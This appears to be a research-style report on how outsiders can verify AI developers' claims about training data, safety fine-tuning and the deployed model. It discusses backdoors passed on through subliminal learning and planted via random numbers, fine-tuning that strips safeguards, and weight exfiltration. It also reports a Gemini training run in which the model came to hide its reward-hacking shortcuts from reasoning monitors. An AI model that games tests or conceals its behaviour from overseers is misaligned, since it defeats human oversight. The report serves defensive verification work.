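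The effect may also occur with more dangerous traits. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens as well as from the numbers, so a record of only the text would omit part of their training data.

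Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on LoRA fine-tuning settings and on using similar prompts in training and testing, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, saw it when they trained all the weights of a small model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in some models but found essentially none in Ministral.

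The effect is usually strongest when the teacher and student come from the same base model. Tang and colleagues found that 97% of such students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison model did. When the two models had different starting weights and data order, the share fell to 19%, and the preference was usually much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. The main risk is therefore to developers who use one version of a model to write training data for another.

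This makes some data claims ambiguous. Suppose a developer says that it used no medical records, but one of its datasets was generated by a model trained on them. The claim is true of the documents used to train the new model, but not of everything that influenced those documents. The dataset might even include a patient's details that the earlier model had memorized. The same weakness affects Writer's claim that its fine-tuning answers contain no scraped personal data because they are synthetic.

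A developer's claim about training data would be clearer if the developer stated whether it covers only the documents used in training or also the data used to train any model that wrote them. To support the broader claim, the developer needs a training record for each of those models. If one belongs to another company that keeps its training data secret, the developer can only say that it doesn't know what that model was trained on.

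### What can outsiders learn from the finished model?

An outsider without access to training records can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a certain document. This is called membership inference. The simplest method is to measure how well the model predicts the document and guess "yes" if the error is low. This can produce false positives because a model also predicts simple or common text well when it has never seen it.

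Early results overstated how well methods could identify the documents a model was trained on. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) discusses a popular test that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from after 2023 as documents not used in training. A program that only counted words, with no access to the model, identified 94.7% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones. For a fairer test, the researchers took a model partway through training and compared documents it had already been trained on with ones that came later in the same shuffled dataset. None of the six published methods they tried on models with up to 2.8 billion weights did significantly better than guessing.

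Stronger methods compare the model with reference models trained on other data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) showed that these methods can work on models with up to a billion weights. But given one training document and one unseen document, they would correctly pick the training document less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

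Banaei and colleagues measured how well such a comparison could work with a nearly perfect reference. They repeated the last stage of pretraining for a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, in the original data order, but replaced a few passages with new documents. They paired similar documents and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The original model was the reference because it had trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

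Even so, their main method identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once, at a 1% false-alarm rate. If an investigator tested 10,000 documents, 100 of which the developer had trained on, the method would flag about 4 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900. An improved method that set a separate threshold for each type of document found 31.4%. Repetition also helped, and the researchers could identify most papers the model had seen somewhere between four and eight times.

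Whole collections are much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs of documents, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one side of the pairs, at a 5% false-alarm rate. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the original data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier public checkpoint. An outsider investigating a closed model would rarely have a good reference model, or similar documents that the developer definitely hadn't used.

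Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership inference can't prove that a developer used a document, because nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate without knowing how the model would behave if it hadn't seen the document. They recommend planting random text, called a canary, in a document before publishing it. If a publisher picks the canary at random from 1,000 equally likely strings, a model that wasn't trained on it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it as the most predictable. They also accept watermarked text, or getting the model to reproduce the document, as sound evidence.

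*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can limit the share of false identifications in a set of suspected documents, but it needs other documents that the model definitely hasn't seen. All these methods can support an accusation that a developer used certain data, but they miss so many of the documents it did use that they can't clear a developer.

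### What the law requires developers to publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the main datasets and the sources of synthetic data. For text collected from the web, large companies have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary on their websites. The summary has to cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

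These summaries could help a publisher decide whether to investigate, but they don't let anyone check a claim about a particular document. Neither law requires the developer to publish a commitment to the dataset or to connect the summary to the released weights. A website outside the top 10% could supply 250 poisoned documents without appearing in the EU summary.

A commitment would not fully solve this either. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) found that existing systems can't fully verify how developers turn raw data into the final training set. A developer could prove exactly which tokens it trained on, but the public would still have to trust its account of where they came from.

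## Can a developer show that safety fine-tuning was done, and what would that prove?

A developer can show that it carried out the safety fine-tuning it described if a verifier can repeat the procedure from the same starting checkpoint and get the same final weights. This is fairly easy for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. It is much harder for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during training.

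### What would a full repeat cost?

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on pretraining with 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. At the same cost per token, fine-tuning on a billion tokens of example answers for three passes would cost about $9,000. A verifier could afford to repeat the entire fine-tuning run, which would leave no unchecked steps where the developer could have used other data.

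Reinforcement learning takes a much larger share of the computing. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the budget for all training after pretraining for V3.2, an earlier model, was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the model's reinforcement learning was on the scale of pretraining. For the $100 million model, repeating this training in full might therefore cost $10 million to $100 million.

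Most of that training aims to improve reasoning or coding rather than safety, but a verifier can't always separate the two. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, so every update could affect all three.

### Why is reinforcement learning hard to replay?

Without batch-invariant software, a rollout can depend on what else the inference engine is processing, and deterministic modes don't always fix this. Xin and colleagues tested rollouts with fixed random seeds in SGLang's deterministic mode. The rollouts changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different method to select tokens.

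The inference engine also often uses outdated weights. Many developers keep it generating text while the training engine updates the weights, so that chips don't sit idle. A long rollout might begin with version 100 of the weights and end with version 101, and the training engine might not use it until step 104. To regenerate the rollout, a verifier needs both versions and the exact token at which the inference engine switched.

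Training can be harder to reproduce for agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools. If an agent searched the web during training, the same search might return different pages a month later. A verifier can repeat a calculation in a saved copy of the developer's test environment, but can't restore a live website to its earlier state.

The scores can be just as hard to reproduce. If the grader is a program that runs tests on the model's code, the verifier can run it again. If the grader is another model, the verifier needs its weights and instructions, and an outside supplier may have since replaced it. If the grader is a person, nobody can re-run the judgement, and even the same person might score the answer differently the next day.

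### Recording the rollouts

The practical answer is to treat the rollouts and scores as recorded data. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. Before the run, the developer commits to the starting checkpoint, prompts, graders and training code, and to a rule that gives each rollout its random seed.
2. During the run, it saves every rollout with its tool responses, score and seed, and notes which version of the weights wrote each part. It publishes a Merkle root of these records at regular intervals.
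3. The verifier replays the weight updates exactly, using the saved rollouts and scores in their original order.
4. The verifier picks some rollouts at random and checks whether the recorded weights would have produced them.
5. It runs the graders again on the same sample, where that is possible.

The text of the rollouts takes up little space. At four bytes per token, a trillion tokens would need 4 TB, about as much as one full checkpoint of a 405-billion-weight model. The verifier can also avoid repeating most of the generation, which usually takes more time than the weight updates.

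A verifier can check a rollout without generating it again. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the engine uses a random number between 0 and 1 to choose one. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and numbers below 0.7 select "yes". If the committed seed gives 0.62, the next token has to be "yes". The verifier can feed the whole recorded text into the model, calculate the probabilities at every position in one pass, and check that each token is the one the seed selects. Without a committed seed, the verifier could show only that the model might have generated the text.

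This depends on the model computing the same probabilities for a text when it reads it as when it generated it. The rollouts that Xin and colleagues replayed exactly also met this condition, though their engine generated them 8% to 16% more slowly than with standard settings. The researchers have not yet extended the work to reinforcement learning for agents.

Even if every check passes, the verifier still has to trust the developer about several things. The developer may have invented a human grader's score, or the grader may have ignored the instructions. The verifier could ask other people to regrade a sample, but honest graders also disagree. A recorded web page may also be false unless a system outside the developer's control also recorded the page.

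The developer could also generate eight rollouts for each prompt and keep only those that suit a hidden purpose. Every saved rollout would be genuine, but the selection would shape the model. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the prompts and seeds in advance and account for every rollout it discards.

As in pretraining, random checks can miss a small fraction of false records. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen rollouts pass, a run with 10 million could still contain nearly 10,000 false ones.

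### Google's misapplied penalty

A developer may also carry out a procedure it didn't intend. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Developers read the written reasoning, in which the model works through a task before answering, partly to catch this behaviour.

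Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

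If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 out of every 100 shortcuts at the start to 46 out of 126 by the end. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

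Whether comparing the declared and executed procedures would have caught the mistake depends on what the developer declared. If it had said only that it penalised shortcuts, the run would have matched that description. If it had committed to the faulty code and the verifier had replayed that code, the results would have matched bit for bit, as with the xz back door.

The comparison would work if the developer had separately stated that no score may depend on the reasoning. A verifier could take some recorded rollouts, delete the reasoning and run the graders again. Any score that changed must have depended on the reasoning. The verifier wouldn't need to repeat any training, and a small sample would be enough because such a mistake would probably affect many rollouts.

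According to Dragan and Popa, Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and this incident illustrates why. "We didn't train on the reasoning" is a useful safety claim because it concerns a specific step that a verifier can test. But that test would only have revealed that the penalty was in the wrong place. Google had to examine the model's behaviour and compare it with another run to learn that the penalty had led the model to hide its shortcuts.

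### Later training can undo safety training

A perfect record of safety fine-tuning is of little use if the developer kept training the model afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews studies in which fine-tuning made relatively safe models behave harmfully, even when the new data were harmless. It concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

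The danger is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some studies they cite weakened closed models through services that let customers fine-tune them without seeing the weights. A record for the original model doesn't support claims about any of these modified versions.

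The verifier therefore has to check every training step between the safety fine-tuning and the released weights, including steps that seem unrelated to safety, and any updates after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. A replay of the update could have passed, because the update could have caused this behavior even if OpenAI had followed its training plan.

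Similar procedures can also have different effects. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which removing dangerous biology from pretraining data greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject, but another study found a version of this filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The evidence so far suggests that removing a whole field of science or engineering creates more durable safeguards than filtering for simpler traits, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers often don't report how much data they removed, so readers may learn little about the result from a true statement that the data was "filtered".

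### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

A replay reuses the random numbers from the original run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that for some models, whoever picks those numbers can hide a backdoor without changing the data or the training procedure.

One proof is about a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features. Each unit in its first layer multiplies the inputs by random numbers, adds the results and takes the cosine of the total. Training adjusts only how the network combines these cosines to reach an answer.

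An honest trainer draws the first layer's weights from a bell curve, but a dishonest one can choose a secret direction and draw weights that look the same while following a hidden pattern along that direction. If an attacker then moves an input slightly in the secret direction, every cosine the layer computes shifts by about half a cycle and changes sign, so the network gives the opposite answer. If certain problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe, nobody could efficiently tell this network from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and training data.

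An exact replay would not help because the trainer followed the declared procedure. Another backdoor in the paper adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a finished classifier. Nobody can feasibly find that backdoor by testing the classifier's outputs, but replay would expose it because the declared training would not have produced the signature check.

The proof about random numbers shows that a matching replay can't, in general, rule out backdoors, though it doesn't cover language models, in which training normally changes every layer. In safety fine-tuning, random numbers can affect the order of the examples and the content of every rollout, so a developer who controls them has some influence over what the model learns.

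Having someone else supply the random numbers solves part of the problem. Public services such as drand, which several independent organisations run together, publish a new random number every few seconds. A developer could commit to its code, data and settings, and announce that it will use the number published at noon the next day as its seed. It couldn't know the number in advance, and anyone could later confirm that it had used the right one.

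The developer needs to fix its data and code before it sees the public random number, because otherwise it could adjust them to suit the number. Even then, it could start many runs with different public numbers and release the model it liked best. At $9,000 per run, 1,000 attempts at the supervised fine-tuning in the earlier example would cost $9 million. The developer therefore also needs to log abandoned runs. Public randomness can't remove a backdoor that was already in the base model or that comes from poisoned data.

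### Are the claims precise enough to check?

Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation organisation METR, raises a more basic objection to plans for verifying safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either. Many companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

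Cotra thinks new evidence is needed more. Investigators should form hypotheses about how a model might be dangerous, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of what they find as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could draw their own conclusions from the evidence. Other companies could also learn which safety methods work, which public reports often leave out too much detail to show.

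This is a good reason not to spend large sums proving vague statements. But the records needed for a replay would also help the investigators Cotra has in mind, who could, for example, search the fine-tuning data for questions that resemble a benchmark, or retrain the model without those questions. They would need to compare several runs of each version, since chance differences between seeds can be large.

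Three days after Cotra's article, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines that could lead to more precise claims. OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

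*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's proposed safety review of a training run would work. The safety case covers alignment training, how the model is isolated from other systems, and live monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's outputs, such as writing training data or scoring answers.

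Several of these guidelines could become claims that a verifier can test:

| OpenAI's guideline | A checkable claim based on it |
|---|---|
| Complete the safety case before training starts or continues | The developer published a commitment to the final document before the first training step it covers |
| Keep tamper-proof records of agents' interactions | Every rollout used in a randomly chosen training step is in the committed record |
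| Pause training if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | No training step took place between the missed deadline and a decision to resume |
| Trace the uses of a misaligned model's outputs | The developer has listed every later dataset and score that came from that model |
| Review the training data and improve the graders | The reviewers examined these files on these dates and recorded these problems |

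The last claim is the weakest, because a record of a review can't show whether the reviewers missed something. The others are more precise, but they concern how the developer managed the run, and all of these claims could be true of a run that produced a dangerous model.

OpenAI also wants researchers to investigate serious incidents by experiment. 卜 reports that the researchers would repeat training with selected parts removed, or generate new samples, to learn what caused the misaligned behaviour. This is closer to what Cotra recommends. Reliable records would let them start from the same checkpoint and data as the run that went wrong.

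### Trying the recipe on a smaller model

Outsiders could also test a safety procedure on a small model that the developer releases for the purpose. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring every frontier developer to publish such an "analog model" within three months of deploying the large one. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights, a similar design and the same training data. For a model the size of V4-Pro, the analog would have 8 to 80 billion weights.

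An 8-billion-weight analog would cost about $93,000 by the paper's estimate, including $70,053 for training from scratch and $8,603 for safety fine-tuning. The $70,053 seems far too low for a model trained on the same data as a frontier model. It pays for 5,700 GPU-hours. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so an H100 running at 400 trillion operations a second could process only about 170 billion tokens in that time. Training on all 33 trillion of V4-Pro's tokens would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $13.5 million at the paper's prices. A mixture-of-experts version would cost less because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

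At an estimated $8,603 per fine-tuning run, outsiders could repeat the safety training with 20 different seeds for about $172,000 and see how much the results vary. They might also discover that the developer had left a step out of its published recipe.

But the analog that the proposal defines wouldn't test the recipe. The small model would get its later training by distillation, learning to imitate the large model's outputs. If it refused harmful requests, this might only show that the large model refused them too. To test the recipe, the developer would have to apply the same fine-tuning code, data and graders to the small base model.

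It is uncertain whether the result would carry over to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments on steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. Researchers found a vector that switched off a backdoor in a model with half a billion weights and adapted it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where it cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. Another group transferred vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

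These results are encouraging, but the larger model in each pair was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The experiments also moved a specific adjustment from one model to another, which doesn't show that the same training makes both models safe. A small model may be unable to find the shortcuts a more capable one would take, so it may never receive the penalties meant to discourage them. For the same reason, Google's small run can't show how strongly a misplaced penalty would affect its largest models.

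Developers could make the comparison more informative by releasing analogs of several sizes. If the recipe's effect stayed much the same from 1 billion to 80 billion weights, outsiders would have more reason to expect a similar effect in the full model. They would still need evidence that the developer had used that recipe on the full model. An auditor with confidential access could compare the hashes of the public fine-tuning code and data with those in the full model's training record, then replay some of the recorded updates.

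## How can outsiders tell that the model in use is the one that was tested?

A hash identifies the tested weights, so nobody has to re-run training to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. Outsiders still have to find out whether those weights produced a particular answer.

Customers can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from the tested model. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that a provider could send a request to a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text on the server, and the reply would still look competent.

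### What should "the same model" include?

A service can behave differently even if nobody changes the file that the tester hashed. Many providers save money through quantisation, which means rounding the model's weights to fewer bits. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so a weight of 0.37 might become 0.4. If the server rounds the weights when it loads the file, the file's hash stays the same.

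The provider can also change the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, warns that a company or a rogue employee could do this without users knowing. In May 2025, someone at xAI made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its Grok chatbot on X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

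| Part of the service | Example of a change | Would the hash of the tested file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer fine-tunes the model again | Yes, if someone hashes the weights in use |
| Number format | The server rounds the weights to 4 bits while loading them | No |
| System prompt | An employee deletes an instruction to refuse certain requests | No |
| Filters | The provider turns off a filter for dangerous biology | No |
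| Routing | The service sends simple questions to a smaller model | No |
| Sampling settings | The server chooses unlikely words more often | No |

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, precisely define a fixed set-up for running a model. It includes the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects the results. They treat the prompt as an input, and their definition doesn't cover filters that act on the finished text. That is reasonable for engineers who want repeatable arithmetic, but a safety test usually depends on the prompt and filters too.

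For a safety claim, "the same model" should therefore mean a model that matches the tested one on every row of the table. A developer could list these details in one file and publish the file's hash with the test results. Providers often edit system prompts, so the developer would also have to state which changes it may make without new tests.

### Known mismatches

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. This was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and Meta had released different weights to the public. The public version ranked 32nd when the site added it. Comparing hashes of the two sets of weights would have immediately shown that they differed.

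Other mismatches are accidents. Anthropic reported that in August 2025 a bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A separate fault on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The weights were fine, so checking them alone would have missed this fault.

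### Testing through a public interface

A customer who can only send prompts and read answers has to rely on statistics. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford introduced model equality testing. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two groups of answers could have come from the same source.

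One version scores the similarity of two answers by how many positions have the same text. Suppose the average similarity is 0.42 among the service's answers, 0.40 among the trusted copy's answers, and 0.35 between the groups. The test adds the first two and subtracts twice the third:

0.42 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.12

If both groups came from the same model, the result would be close to zero. To find out whether 0.12 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a result at least that high.

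With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across different alterations. The researchers also tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two of the 11. The test couldn't show why the answers differed. A provider might have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings.

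Substitution is harder to detect if a provider tries to hide it. The provider could swap the model for only a small share of requests, or recognise the tester's prompts and send those to the genuine model. Will Cai and colleagues examined such tactics in 2025 and found that tests based only on text were unreliable against subtle or adaptive substitution. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

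A tester needs far less text when the service reports token probabilities. In 2025, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues showed that they could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by repeatedly requesting a single token and averaging its probabilities. Their method cost about a thousandth as much as earlier ones.

The tester has to average because the probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on Nvidia and Huawei chips, varying which other prompts were processed alongside each prompt. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. The pattern was similar for every model and chip. A tester should therefore expect more noise in mid-range probabilities, and could measure it in advance to avoid mistaking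 it for a change of model.

These methods need something to compare the service with. For a closed model, an evaluator could save answers from the public interface during its safety tests and repeat the prompts later. This would help reveal later changes, but not whether the developer had given the evaluator special access to a different model.

### Recomputing answers

An auditor with the weights can check whether individual answers came from the tested model. The provider records each prompt, answer, random seed and the settings used, and the auditor recomputes a random sample. As with rollouts from reinforcement learning, the auditor can run the model over the recorded text in one pass instead of generating it again.

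Rounding differences make some answers fail an exact comparison even when the provider used the tested model. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7000 on the provider's chip and 0.6998 on the auditor's, a random number of 0.6999 selects "yes" on the first and "no" on the second. DiFR, the 2025 method behind Amodo's pilot, therefore measures how close each recorded token came to being the auditor's choice. A near miss counts for little, but frequent or large misses suggest that the provider used different weights or settings.

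In tests, DiFR compared about 300 tokens of output from a model quantised to 4 bits with the same amount from the original, and correctly identified the quantised one more than 99.9% of the time. A second version needed only two tokens, but the provider also had to send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations.

A smaller alteration is harder to distinguish from rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, also from 2025, describes a detector for attackers who smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the detector cut the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise send, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. An auditor could use such a detector to rule out replacement of the whole model, but not every small change to an answer.

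Deterministic software would remove the need for a tolerance, but the existing versions don't always work. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of the inference engines vLLM and SGLang by changing how the engines grouped requests, split long prompts and reused earlier work. They also compared generating text one token at a time with processing it in one pass, which is the comparison an auditor needs.

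On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, three of the four deterministic set-ups passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. When the researchers compared generating with reading, the best set-up matched only 192 times out of 384. The comparisons required identical bits, so many of the mismatches may not have changed the text, but an auditor who applied the same standard would wrongly accuse an honest provider.

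Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It fixes the choice of kernels in advance. The researchers used computer-checked proofs to show that grouping requests or reusing earlier work doesn't change the results, but the proofs rely on parts they didn't verify, such as the compiler. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than SGLang's.

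Recomputing also requires access to customers' conversations, which may be confidential. Customers could volunteer their own conversations for checking, or the auditor could work at a guarded site like those in Cankaya's design. The provider must also be unable to leave suspicious answers out of the log. Customers could help by keeping the answers they receive and checking that the log contains them.

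### Attestation

Trusted hardware can sign a statement of which software and weights it loaded, so the customer needs neither a log nor a copy of the weights. If the statement includes the server's encryption key, the customer knows that the answer came through a connection to that server. The statement can also cover the system prompt, filters and routing program if they all run inside the protected area. This method, called attestation, therefore suits the broad definition of "the same model" better than a check of the weights alone.

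The customer still needs someone to confirm that the hashes in the statement belong to the tested set-up. Every software update changes these hashes, so a tester or public register would have to keep up with the provider's releases.

The main obstacle is the size of the largest models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, their weights take up several terabytes, and current protected hardware is generally unsuitable for running them. Physical attacks on the chips also remain a risk.

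### Zero-knowledge proofs of single answers

Zero-knowledge proofs that committed weights produced an answer have recently become much faster. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a speaker's account of a talk on these proofs, reports that they take 1.5 seconds per token for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, down from 3,600 three years earlier. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight model on one processor core.

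In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. It works in two stages:

1. The provider spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights. One commitment covers about 16 million requests.
2. After the model answers, a GPU produces a proof that the committed weights generated those tokens. The customer checks it on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds.

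*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 can generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. That speed requires processing 24 requests at once, which takes nearly four minutes. A single request of 1,024 tokens takes about one minute. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

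Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a provider is unlikely to prove every one. But FlashProve can prove an answer after it has been generated, so the provider could first commit to all its answers and then let an auditor pick some at random to be proved. If 1% of the answers came from another model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If each answer were 1,024 tokens long, proving all 300 would take one H100 about 47 minutes.

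FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too few for most work by AI agents. Attestable, a startup that announced a similar system in August 2026, allows about 16,000, but noze notes that Attestable's published speeds are early results. FlashProve's speed tests used a 4-bit version of Maverick, while the ordinary service it was compared with ran an 8-bit version. A provider would have to prove the same version it serves, or the proof would apply to a slightly different model.

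The software could contain mistakes as well. FlashProve's designers wrote its main security guarantees as computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the designers don't promise that the paper, the proofs and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Even a flawless proof covers only the calculation it describes. If the provider adds a hidden system prompt, the proof has to include that prompt or a commitment to it. A proof about the weights also would not show whether a filter blocked an earlier answer.

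Providers that already use cryptography to hide customers' prompts may have a faster option. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a check that reuses this protection. On a 7-billion-weight model, it was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method. However, it provides different guarantees, and the comparison predates FlashProve.

### What became of Anthropic's commitment

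Before releasing FlashProve, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", which would make a model's outputs "attributable to a specific set of model weights". In May 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap listed this among its "moonshot" security projects, with deadlines in September.

On October 19, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. Its prototype runs on the company's production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic had also begun signing all of its internal token traffic, and doing so had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. It renamed the project "inference verification" because it now thinks that there are several ways to protect the text and that cryptographic proof may not be necessary.

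The update doesn't explain how the prototype works or mention any way for customers to use it. A signature alone doesn't show which weights produced the text. Two weeks later, Anthropic released FlashProve for anyone to inspect, with results for Meta's model but not for Claude. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) argues that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. So Anthropic has kept its commitment to build a prototype, but the published work doesn't let an outsider check an answer from Claude.

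### Should inference checks come before training checks?

Checking a finished model takes much less work than checking how a developer trained it, because an auditor can recompute an answer in seconds without the training data. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that developers have their own reasons to build these checks, since the checks can reveal tampering by an employee or an intruder. The fault Anthropic found supports this argument because it turned up in a system built for the company's own security.

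Inference checks could also support an international pause on training. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the verification tools aren't ready. With better tools, the data centres could keep serving customers while inspectors checked that they weren't training new models. Cankaya's design could enforce a list of approved models and approved software for running them as agents.

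Confirming that an approved model wrote the sampled answers would not rule out hidden training. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating rollouts, which uses chips in the same way as answering customers. A developer could generate rollouts with an approved model, smuggle them out and train on them elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden data. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work under that limit, unless AI greatly sped up the research. The 2025 detector's figure of 0.5% is about 50 times as high, if the two measures are comparable.

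In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into this approach. Lui notes a growing interest in verifying inference first and cites AI 2040, a plan that would verify training only later. Lui doesn't call inference checks useless or recommend going straight to training checks.

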